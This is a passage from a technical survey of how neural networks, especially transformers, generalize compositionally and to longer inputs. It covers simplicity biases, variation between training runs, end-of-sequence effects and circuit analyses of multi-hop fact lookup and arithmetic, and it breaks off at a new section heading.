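On the string operations, equivalences also led step-by-step models to sometimes write wrong intermediate results followed by the right answer, as Zhao and colleagues' networks did. On the random tables, which allow no such shortcut, accuracy was the same whether Pruthi and colleagues scored only the answer or every step.

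### Equivalent programs

To test whether equivalence also matters for a larger model and realistic code, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of Python programs from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. They chose nine problems, each with six different solutions, which are composition equivalent because they solve the same problem.

The experimenters added four of the six programs to the training data for none, five or all nine of the problems, keeping the total number of examples constant. Accuracy rose substantially when the training data included equivalent programs, but fine-tuning on other code without them hardly helped. The pattern held when the experimenters replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply linking names to outputs.

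Results varied between problems. On *distanceTraveled*, the model did reasonably well only after training on equivalent programs, while on *minLength* it improved without them. Nine problems are a small sample, and programs for the same problem can share code as well as an overall function. Pruthi and colleagues say that they could not control length, order or module coverage here, and they don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. Their controlled results cover only operations in a single sequence, and may not hold for programs with branches or formulas with nested parts.

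### Scale and coverage

There is also evidence that networks can learn to compose from limited data. In 2025, Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued that scaling can lead to compositional generalization. The same year, Abedsoltan and colleagues asked whether learning from d tasks can generalize to dᵗ tasks. If each of a task's t steps has d options, there are dᵗ possible tasks, so with ten options and five steps, a network trained on ten tasks would have to generalize to 100,000.

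Older results on scale were less encouraging. Kim and Linzen got no gain from a larger transformer. *\*-CFQ* (2020) found that more training data kept reducing errors on new combinations, but the task stayed difficult at every size tested. Larger networks and data sets can help only if the examples favour the right rule. For example, a million more examples of "jump" on its own wouldn't show how it combines with "twice".

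Differences in coverage may explain why many of these findings seem to conflict. Pruthi and colleagues relate their measure to a condition called connected support, which Redhardt and colleagues use, and to similar requirements in other work. These conditions require every operation to occur in each position and the training combinations to be varied enough. Earlier experiments usually drew training and test chains uniformly from the same pool, which tends to satisfy these conditions. A network can succeed in such experiments but fail when an operation appears in a position where the network has rarely practiced it. But coverage alone isn't enough for a direct model, as the zero scores on randomly divided chains show.

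The coverage principle, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2025, concerns which parts of an input are interchangeable when a fixed task receives new inputs. If Ann and Bob have the same employer, for example, exchanging their names in "the city of Ann's employer" doesn't change the answer. Pruthi and colleagues' equivalence instead relates whole chains of operations. With either kind of equivalence, a network can answer an unfamiliar question by treating it as a familiar one.

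### Looking for composition in the vectors

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a network composes operations or recognizes equivalent tasks. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, therefore examined the vectors inside a network. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If the mapping h from expressions to their vectors is a homomorphism, the same operation turns h(jump) into h(jump twice) and h(walk) into h(walk twice). An and Du trained a small function to predict the vector for a combined expression from the vectors for its parts, and called the function's average squared error the homomorphism error.

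One study tested very small transformers on SCAN-like commands, adding up to 15 meaningless words to the training inputs. As more words were added, the homomorphism error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on the test commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve based on this error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy, but accuracy varied by only five percentage points. Training the networks to keep the error low brought a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023).

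The error may have little to do with composition. An and Du define the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". In the version used for training, the prediction function receives both vectors, so it could calculate the target exactly regardless of what the network had learned about "twice". The test commands were also all longer than the training commands. They contained 5 to 12 actions, while most of the networks had trained on at most two. The accuracy figures therefore don't separate the effect of new combinations from the effect of new lengths. The method would be more convincing if it predicted which of two equally long chains a network gets wrong.

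### What counts as unseen

Most benchmarks treat a combination as unseen if that exact sequence of operations is missing from the training data. Pruthi and colleagues propose a stricter definition, in which a test chain is new only if it computes a function that no training chain computes. This excludes cases like "sort, filter, mode", where a network can succeed by reusing a familiar function, so a correct answer doesn't show whether it composed the operations.

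Even under the stricter definition, a test chain can nearly match a training chain. For example, "sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" give the same output for about 79% of random six-letter strings. A benchmark could account for this by finding the training chain that agrees most often with each test chain and reporting how well a network would score by applying that training chain instead. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of composition. Inputs on which the two chains differ are the most informative.

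For step-by-step models, a new overall function is a fairly easy test if every operation has already appeared in training in every position and next to every neighbour. Moving an operation to an unfamiliar position is harder, and if a benchmark combines both changes, the results don't show which one caused a failure. The benchmark also needs to score the intermediate results, since a right answer can follow from wrong steps. All of these checks require a complete list of the chains of operations used in training, which is rarely available for pretrained models.

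## Experiments on which of several fitting rules training selects

Suppose a network reads strings of bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the second bit, x₂, is +1 in every training example. The rules "output x₁" and "output x₁ · x₂" agree on all the training data but give opposite answers whenever x₂ is −1. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, trained networks on data with gaps like this one and tested them on the missing inputs. Most of the networks had learned something close to x₁.

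### The minimum-degree bias

A weighted sum of products of bits can represent any function of n bits. The function's degree is the number of bits in its longest product, so x₁ has degree 1 and x₁ · x₂ has degree 2. If −1 stands for a one and +1 for a zero, PARITY is the product of all n bits, so it has degree n, the highest possible.

Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend to fit the training data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products, a tendency called the minimum-degree bias. If the intended rule in the example is x₁ · x₂, a network that learned x₁ instead gets every string with x₂ = −1 wrong.

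The bias can also distort a majority vote. Suppose three people cast votes x₁, x₂ and x₃, each yes (+1) or no (−1), and the first two never both vote no in the training data. The majority is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 3. On the training data, it always equals (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2, which has degree 2. If the first two people vote no and the third votes yes, the lower-degree formula gives +1, although the majority is −1.

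The strength of the evidence depends on the type of network:

| Network | Evidence for the bias | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random features model, in which only the output weights change | proved | few relevant bits, very many inputs and hidden units, suitable activation function |
| Diagonal linear networks and two-layer linear networks | proved | linear target, one frozen bit, small initial weights |
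| Transformers without a causal mask | observed, strong | three functions of 15 bits |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks | observed, weaker | the same three functions |
| Transformers with a causal mask | observed for most bit positions | products of two bits among 16 |

In the random features model, the bias arises because higher-degree products need larger output weights. With d input bits, the squared size of the output weights must grow at least as fast as dᵏ to produce a product of k bits. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it uses a lower-degree product when one is available. No such proof exists for transformers.

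Language models use a causal mask, and there the results were less uniform. Abbe and colleagues trained masked transformers on a product of two bits, with one of them frozen at +1. If xᵢ is the frozen bit, the learned function has the form (1 − α) · xⱼ + α · xᵢxⱼ, where α = 0 is the lower-degree rule and α = 1 is the product:

| Bits in the product | Frozen bit | α with NoPE | α with position vectors |
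|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |

At α = 0.55, changing the frozen bit to −1 gives an output of −0.1 · xⱼ, which is close to zero and matches neither rule. Abbe and colleagues leave the reason for this pattern open. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports that the bias is also weaker in several settings where inputs can take more than two values.

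For PARITY, the bias predicts failure when training strings contain few ones. Suppose strings have three bits, with 0 written as +1 and 1 as −1, and each training string contains at most one 1. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 then gives the right answer on every training string, but on a string with two ones it gives −3 instead of +1. Abbe and colleagues prove that if training strings contain at most r ones, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them all. For the parity of 15 bits with r = 6, that function's average squared error is more than nine million. They offer this as an explanation for the PARITY failures that Anil and colleagues reported, but they tested it on an ordinary feed-forward network rather than a transformer. The fewer ones the training strings contained, the less weight the network gave to the product of all the bits, which is the parity.

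### Sensitivity to single bits

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains a closely related bias. The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the number of bits that would reverse the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all strings. For 101 bits, it is 1 for the rule "output the first bit", about 8 for MAJORITY and 101 for PARITY. A product of k bits has degree k and sensitivity k, so a bias toward low sensitivity also disfavors high degree.

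Attention averages over the input, so flipping one of n bits typically changes the average by only about 1/n. In PARITY, that small change has to reverse the answer. Layer normalization, which rescales a vector according to how much its entries vary, can magnify the change. But longer inputs need more magnification, which can make the output highly sensitive to slight changes in the weights.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as sharpness, the average squared change in the output when the weights move slightly in a random direction. For a sufficiently wide transformer that answers +1 or −1, they prove that as inputs get longer, sharpness is at least about

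average sensitivity / n

For PARITY this equals 1, the same as the squared change if every answer moved from ±1 to 0. For MAJORITY it approaches zero, so the theorem predicts no difficulty.

The theorem also explains why a PARITY solution found at one length is unlikely to work at much greater lengths. Training on 20-bit strings can stop at weights close to an exact solution, because the remaining deviation is too small to cause errors at that length. On long enough strings, the same deviation leads to wrong answers, even if the nearby exact solution would work at every length. This problem would remain even if PARITY had a C-RASP program.

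In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. For MAJORITY and two other low-sensitivity functions, sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. With a scratchpad, each step of PARITY depends only on one new bit and the previous result, and sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits.

Hahn and Rofin also tested which function a transformer learns when several fit the training data. They generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few training examples. New transformers trained on these learned functions had lower sharpness than transformers trained on the true functions.

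The theorem covers transformers without a causal mask and describes how the error changes near a solution, not how the parameters change during training. So it explains a preference for insensitive rules only if gradient descent tends to find solutions of low sharpness. Its results for very long inputs may also have little bearing on inputs of ordinary length. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related bias for randomly initialized transformers. This bias implies that even "output the first bit" should be effectively unlearnable, but transformers do learn it at practical lengths.

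Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee length generalization. In the memory-cell task with random a's, b's and e's, there are on average only 1.5 tokens per string where a change could alter the answer, yet transformers fail on longer strings.

### Differences between training runs

A bias does not seem to fully determine which rule training selects, because otherwise identical runs can generalize differently. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on additions of up to 40 digits, using units-first answers, signpost tokens and randomized positions. They compared ten runs that used the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All ten reached almost zero training loss and perfect accuracy on new sums of familiar lengths. Their accuracy on longer sums varied widely, and the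 best run got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right.

The order of the training examples mattered too. Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders and found that accuracy on long sums differed greatly between orders, even with the same initial weights. The order mattered much less for some initial weights than for others. Accuracy also fluctuated during training, and neither a tenfold larger network nor stronger weight decay made the results reliable.

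These differences don't necessarily mean that each run learned a different rule. Excluding two runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of the wrong 100-digit answers had only one wrong digit. A rule that didn't work for long numbers would probably produce more wrong digits, so most runs seem to have learned a suitable rule and executed it imperfectly. Because errors compound over 100 digits, small differences in reliability can produce large differences in the score.

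Another experiment points more towards a difference in what the networks learned. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small RoPE transformers from hundreds of random starts on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many network sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so requiring every digit to be right wasn't their only cause.

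One-layer networks never generalized at any width, although they were perfect at familiar lengths. With eight heads per layer, successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers and became gradually more common as more layers were added. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. Comparing methods or sizes using one run each could therefore give a misleading result.

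In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, longer training examples helped much more than larger networks. Networks trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalize to longer inputs at all, even though they had four times as many examples as those trained on up to 40. Networks trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits generalized to about 25, 45 and 100 digits. This agrees with the theory that longer examples eliminate competing rules that additional short examples cannot.

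### Learning when to stop

Zhou and colleagues' networks regularly ended long answers too early with some position encodings. Models usually learn when to stop from a special end-of-sequence token placed after each training answer. If no training answer has more than 22 actions, both "stop when the command is complete" and "stop when the command is complete or after 22 actions" fit the data.

Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained networks on SCAN commands with and without this token. To test whether the actions themselves were right, they also prevented networks from stopping and cut the output at the correct length. The transformers' median accuracy over five runs was:

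| Length limit in training | Trained with the token, free to stop | Trained with the token, stopping blocked | Trained without the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 26 | 0% | 76% | 82% |
| 28 | 0% | 57% | 85% |
| 33 | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| 40 | 0% | 97% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from blocking the end-of-sequence token at test time, so the networks could often produce the right actions but stopped too soon. Training without the token usually raised accuracy further, which suggests that learning to predict the end also affected how the networks chose actions. At the limit of 22, a network that failed on every new combination could score only about 20%. The networks scored 53%, so they handled many of the new combinations, which the usual score of zero does not show.

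Newman and colleagues looked for the cause in the internal states of LSTMs. On a bracket-matching task, LSTMs trained with the end-of-sequence token arranged these states by position in the sequence, even though the task didn't require it. At ten times the training length, their accuracy at closing brackets was 60–68%, compared with 86–98% for LSTMs trained without the token. The researchers did not examine transformers' internal states in this way, so transformers may fail for a different reason.

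Removing the end-of-sequence token did not consistently help in German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues suggest that sentences contain other clues to their length. A model trained without the token also needs another way to decide when to stop, since the correct length is unknown in ordinary use.

### One solution or one for each length

A network can also fit many training lengths by learning a separate solution for each. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* by measuring how many examples networks needed. The task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after division by m, which is PARITY when m = 2. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new lists of the same lengths.

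They then compared one network that learned all lengths from 2 to L with separate networks for each length:

sharing factor = total examples for the separate networks / examples for the joint network

A sharing factor above 1 means that examples of one length help with others. For m = 5, a transformer that wrote out the running totals needed 30 examples to learn lists of 10 numbers and 34 to learn lists of 30, but about 1,100 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 together. The sharing factor was 0.28, so separate networks for each length needed less than a third as many examples in total.

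Recurrent networks had factors well above 1 when they had to output each running total right after reading the corresponding number. In this format they were also perfect at twice the training length for m = 5. Transformers did little better than chance at that length in every format. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn mostly separate solutions, which compete when the network has to write out its steps.

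The layout of the examples may explain part of this result. The transformer wrote its running totals after the whole list, so the distance back to the number it needed depended on the list's length, as in the usual PARITY scratchpad. Only the joint network had to handle more than one such distance. But the layout can't explain the results when each total came immediately after its number, where the transformer's factor was also about 1 or lower. Jelassi and colleagues' multiplication networks failed at lengths skipped in training, which also suggests separate solutions, but only a study of the circuits could confirm them.

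Without written steps, the transformer learned the parity of 10 bits from 364 examples but did not learn it for 20 bits within the training limit. An LSTM learned the 20-bit version from 252 examples. Parity is an easy rule for an LSTM, which updates a stored state after every bit.

### Simple for a network and simple for people

Whether training prefers simple rules depends on how one measures simplicity. PARITY is simple enough to describe in one sentence and compute with a two-state machine, but it has the highest possible degree and sensitivity. The RASP-L conjecture measures simplicity by program length. Abbe and colleagues cite an experiment on the rule "all bits are true" in which transformers did not learn the lowest-degree function. The researchers who ran it conjecture that the networks learned the shortest RASP-L program.

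Abbe and colleagues regard this as a special case because every input bit was relevant. They found a similar exception when they trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one frozen. When the input contained only those four bits, the network almost recovered the full product. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the product of three bits instead.

Researchers also disagree about sensitivity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has drawbacks and proposes measuring how stable the output is under noise. The claim that training prefers simple rules explains very little if researchers choose a measure of simplicity only after seeing what a network learned. Researchers can use degree and sensitivity to make predictions in advance for functions of bits, but not yet to make comparable predictions for tasks with long outputs, such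 as addition or SCAN.

The simplest rule for a network may be the wrong one, even when simplicity is measured accurately. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy inputs can miss the true function because they are biased towards simple ones, while LSTMs do not fail in this way. In the frozen-bit example, by contrast, choosing x₁ is wrong only because the designer intended another rule. A person who had never seen x₂ change might reasonably make the same choice.

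One remedy is to change what counts as simple during training. Abbe and colleagues used a target that arranges 15 bits in a circle and adds up the products of every three neighbours. The training data contained no strings in which the first three bits were all −1, and a transformer replaced the product of those bits with lower-degree terms. The researchers then added a penalty for changing the output when the bits were reordered. The penalty encoded the designer's knowledge that all the bits play the same role, which the training data could not supply. With the penalty, the network recovered most of the missing product, and its average error on the unseen strings fell from 8.14 to 0.95.

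## Studies of the circuits inside trained networks

A network that fails outside its training data may lack a general algorithm, have one that can't access all the facts it needs, or have one that operates alongside shortcuts. Accuracy alone often can't distinguish these cases, since each can produce the same wrong answers. Researchers therefore look for the circuit that computes an answer, which consists of attention heads and feed-forward layers.

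Most of the evidence comes from probing and activation patching. In probing, researchers train a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict some quantity from a network's internal vectors. If its predictions are accurate on new inputs, the vectors contain that information, though the network may not use it. In activation patching, researchers run the network on one input but replace one of its internal vectors with the corresponding vector from a run on another input. If the answer changes, that vector influences the answer.

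### Shortcuts that count

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time, so it takes 100 steps to process 100 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proves that a transformer can track the machine's state with far fewer layers. Each symbol acts as a function from the old state to the new one, and the network can combine neighbouring functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. For some machines, even fewer layers are enough. To compute PARITY, for example, one attention layer can count the ones, and a feed-forward network can convert the count to odd or even.

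They trained networks of up to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. On new sequences of the same kind, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every machine. Training covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized them.

This PARITY shortcut has the weakness that Anil and colleagues suspected in their models. The network has to learn a separate answer for each count, and some counts are rare in random strings. For example, only about one random 100-bit string in 1,000 has more than 65 ones. Accuracy fell on strings with unusual numbers of ones, even at the training length, and fell sharply on longer strings. Training on shifted positions only partly prevented the drop on longer strings. Transformers that wrote out every state and favoured recent tokens generalized to both unusual counts and longer strings.

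Counting is consistent with the errors on PARITY, but it remains a hypothesis about the mechanism because Liu and colleagues did not trace the circuit. They did find attention patterns that matched one of their constructions on another task, in which a walker moves along a line with a wall at each end. Some heads picked out the last time the walker reached a wall, and moves before that point do not affect its later position.

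### Memory errors at a familiar length

A year later, much the same team studied the memory-cell task in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023). Each instruction is "write", "read" or "ignore", followed by a bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the correct next bit is 0, the last bit written.

All sequences had 256 instructions. In training, 80% of these were "ignore", so the latest write was usually about ten instructions back. The tests used sequences with 98% "ignore", which put the latest write much farther back, or 10%, which put it much closer. Any of these test sequences could have occurred in training, but they would have been rare.

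An LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs. Transformers seemed perfect on ordinary sequences but made scattered errors on both kinds of rare sequence, and the errors varied from run to run. Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers to look for a fix. Changes to the architecture and regularization sometimes reduced errors by a factor of ten or more. Only adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data nearly eliminated them, and even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

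Attention that spreads over too many tokens could explain errors when the latest write is far away, but not when it is close. The researchers therefore added a penalty that made attention focus on fewer tokens, which reduced errors but did not eliminate them. In one single-layer network, they found a head that correctly looked up a single write, but focused strongly on the first write in the sequence instead of the latest.

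A two-layer transformer can represent this task exactly, but the memory cell has no C-RASP program, so it is plausible that training finds only approximate solutions.

### Looking up one fact after another

Suppose Clara's spouse is David, and David was born in Lima. To answer "Clara, spouse, birthplace" in a single pass, without writing out "David" first, a network has to find David and then his birthplace. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied such two-hop questions in eight-layer transformers trained from scratch.

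The training data contained 40,000 single facts about 2,000 invented entities. It also contained composed questions, but these drew on only 95% of the facts. The remaining 5% appeared only on their own.

The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but it could then answer at most 9.2% of new composed questions built from the 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them, a delayed generalization that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined two of the remaining facts, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. Neither a larger network nor a larger set of facts changed this.

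Wang and colleagues located the circuit by changing one token of a question, such as "spouse", and patching single vectors from that run into the original one. They also passed internal vectors directly to the output layer to see which token each vector most resembled. Applied to the example, the circuit works like this:

| Stage | At the token "spouse" | At the token "birthplace" |
|---|---|---|
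| Up to layer 5 | looks up Clara's spouse and stores David | keeps the relation "birthplace" |
| After layer 5 | passes David on | looks up David's birthplace and outputs Lima |

The two lookups happen in different layers, and each layer has its own weights. The upper layers therefore cannot use a fact stored in the lower ones, so the network needs a second copy. Training creates that copy only for facts that appear as the second hop of some composed question. If "David was born in Lima" appears only on its own, the network can store it in the lower layers and answer the single question correctly. Wang and colleagues confirmed that, when asked where Clara's spouse was born, the network still has David and "birthplace" in the right places after layer 5. But the upper layers have no entry for David's birthplace, so the network fails even though it has a general procedure.

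*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports the same asymmetry. Networks could handle an uncomposed fact as the first hop but not as the second. Even the first-hop success disappeared when the experimenters removed the overlap with training examples.

Patching also showed how the circuit developed. When grokking began, David could already be read from the vector at "spouse", but replacing that vector hardly affected the answer, so the network had probably memorized each composed question as a separate fact. By the end, the same replacement had a strong effect. Probing alone would have found the intermediate answer at both stages without showing that the network had started to use it.

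The circuit may also explain why the change happened. Memorizing nine composed questions for each fact in the 95% requires about 380,000 entries, while two lookups require at most 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution with fewer entries, and stronger weight decay did speed up grokking. In Vasylenko and colleagues' experiments on long texts, however, weight decay harmed generalization.

A second task supported the storage explanation. Networks trained to compare two entities, for example by age, could also compare entities whose ages had appeared in training only as single facts. The network looks up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. When the first four layers shared weights with the last four, as in a looped transformer, the network also learned, though slowly, to answer two-hop questions about facts it had seen only individually.

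### Repairing the second lookup

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, left the architecture alone and changed how the training data presented single facts. They added a second version of every fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front:

| Training example | 1st token | 2nd token | 3rd token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed question | Clara | spouse | birthplace | Lima |
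| Single fact, usual version | David | birthplace | | Lima |
| Single fact, added version | placeholder | David | birthplace | Lima |

In a composed question, the network stores David at the second token and completes the lookup at the third. The added version also puts David at the second token and "birthplace" at the third, but it contains no new facts or composed questions.

On a set of 200 entities and 20 relations, accuracy on the uncomposed facts rose from near zero to 100%. On the original set of 2,000 entities, it rose but did not reach 100% before training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that more training would bring it to 100%, but they did not test this.

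They then removed parts of the new data:

- When only the uncomposed facts had the added version, the network failed to compose them.
- When only some of the uncomposed facts had it, accuracy was partial on the small set, and the network failed on the large one.
- When training contained no composed questions at all, the network could not compose any facts.

The first of these results shows that the right position isn't enough. A network can answer "placeholder, David, birthplace" in its lower layers because David is visible from the start, so it doesn't have to store the fact in higher layers. Venuto and Venuto suggest that facts from the 95% link composed questions to the added version because they appear in both. That could lead the network to process all facts in the added version the way it processes the second hop.

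This account is plausible, but they measured only accuracy. Patching the repaired network could reveal whether its upper layers now contain the missing facts. The result still shows that an ordinary transformer can make these compositions, so the original failure was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token. Feed-forward layers then produce the answer, which probes can read accurately from layer 16 onwards. This circuit retained 96% of the model's performance when the researchers replaced everything outside it with average values.

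In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the computation. Many respond to simple patterns. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely. If another neuron made numbers ending in 8 more likely, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both patterns, and further neurons could narrow the answer to 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their automated procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern.

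To test whether the patterns mattered, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. It did not fall to zero because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When the model made mistakes, there were still enough relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker.

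In the one model with public checkpoints, Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually and already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest checkpoint studied. The model showed no sign of switching to a general algorithm like the one in Wang and colleagues' networks.

A rule for results between 150 and 180 does not help with a five-digit sum, so a model that relied only on such rules would have to learn new ones for larger numbers. The study did not test this; in Llama 3, it used only numbers up to 1,000, each of which the model processes as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that process numbers one digit at a time could work differently.

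### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Some networks never learn a circuit that solves the task, even on their training data. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and write the answer with the units digit first. It got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the full answers, in both training and testing. A 12-layer network did no better. Because the networks failed to learn four-digit multiplication, the result doesn't test whether they could generalize to longer numbers.

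Long multiplication can proceed through a running total for each column k:

totalₖ = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ (over all i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

In long multiplication, the total for each position is the sum of its digit products and the carry from the position to its right. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the totals are 2 · 4 = 8, then 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 10, then 1 · 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit numbers, the units digit depends on one product and the thousands digit on ten. The network quickly learned the first two digits and the last digit of the answer, and later the third, but it never learned the four digits between the third and the last.

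Bai and colleagues compared a network that failed at multiplication with one of the same size that got every test answer right. The successful network was first trained with written intermediate steps, which were gradually removed until only the question and answer remained. In its first layer, each head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier token. The second layer collected the products it needed for each column. A probe could read the running totals from this network much more accurately than from the failed one.

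Based on this finding, the researchers trained a new two-layer network without written steps, but with a second objective of predicting the running total from two attention heads. It reached 99% accuracy, which indicates that the architecture could represent a solution that ordinary training had not produced.

The remedy requires someone to know the algorithm and supply its intermediate values, much as position coupling supplies the alignment of digits. The experiments used only four-digit numbers, so they don't show whether either successful network had learned a rule that works for longer ones. Ordinary training isn't always this unsuccessful. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95%.

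Bai and colleagues blame the failure at multiplication on long-range dependencies, where a digit of the answer depends on many distant digits. Wei objects that this distance comes from writing the numbers in a line, and argues that researchers should ask what multiplication requires before choosing a layout. The two views are compatible, since Bai and colleagues explain what goes wrong in the usual layout and Wei avoids that problem by using a grid instead.

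### Compositional vectors without compositional answers

Recent evidence suggests that a network can represent "the clever doctor" by combining separate parts for the word and its role, yet still fail to handle familiar words in new roles.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated the internal vectors of seven language models with the formula

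vector ≈ W · (Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ stands for a word or other item, rᵢ for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b adjust the sum to fit the model's own vectors. When the researchers replaced those vectors with ones computed from the formula, the models' behaviour changed little. They could also edit the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, such edits worked about 90% of the time. The model therefore uses this structure, which a probe alone could not have shown.

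The formula also worked for combinations left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject, but the language model had almost certainly encountered scientists as subjects in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional vectors only for combinations they have trained on. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word. Its vector for "queen" is roughly "king" minus "man" plus "woman", but if "queen" never appeared in training, nothing would move its vector there. They have not tested this explanation on transformers.

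In Wang and colleagues' two-hop circuit, a probe at layer 5 would have found the right person and the right relation even for uncomposed facts, yet the network answered incorrectly.

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared the internal vectors of 12 pretrained models with the models' answers. One task was to judge whether a sentence still holds without its adjective. For example, setting a new record means setting a record, but arresting an alleged thief may not mean arresting a thief. Probes of the vectors did better than chance in all models, while scores for the models' answers varied widely. Llama 2 7B scored 78 on this task, and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.

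Some of this variation probably has little to do with composition. Three models scored exactly 78.49, and on another task five scored exactly 33.33, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer on a balanced yes-or-no test. Those models may have failed to follow the question format. Dhar and colleagues also note that their probes don't show whether the models use the information.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, conclude from earlier studies that compositional representations are necessary for compositional behaviour but not sufficient. The evidence above fits the claim that they are not sufficient. Whether they are necessary depends on what counts as compositional behaviour, because a network can correctly answer new chains of operations by reusing an equivalent chain. In their own experiments, networks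 handled new sentence structures better when the training data contained more ways of building each type of phrase. They argue that it is premature to blame the architecture without similar failures on several kinds of task or a known defect in the network's internal workings.

### Gaps in the explanations

The most complete circuits come from the smallest networks. Bai and colleagues studied a network with two layers, and Wang and colleagues studied one with eight layers and a vocabulary of invented entities. Wang and colleagues also removed weak connections to make their diagram readable, but those connections might matter for unusual inputs. Nikankin and colleagues studied pretrained models and searched for the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit describes successful calculations better than failed ones.

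*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied networks that share weights between layers, reports that a network can generalize after long training without using the expected two-hop circuit, and can form that circuit without grokking. On familiar kinds of question, its networks followed the same path before and after grokking, whereas Wang and colleagues inferred a change from memorization to lookup.

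The order of the steps is also in dispute. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025, since revised) cites later work in which the final answer was readable in an earlier layer than the intermediate entity. In the example, Lima would be readable before David. That doesn't fit a simple sequence of two lookups, although the network may not use the answer at the layer where it is first readable. Patching both vectors could help settle the question.

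## Tests of pretrained and deployed language models

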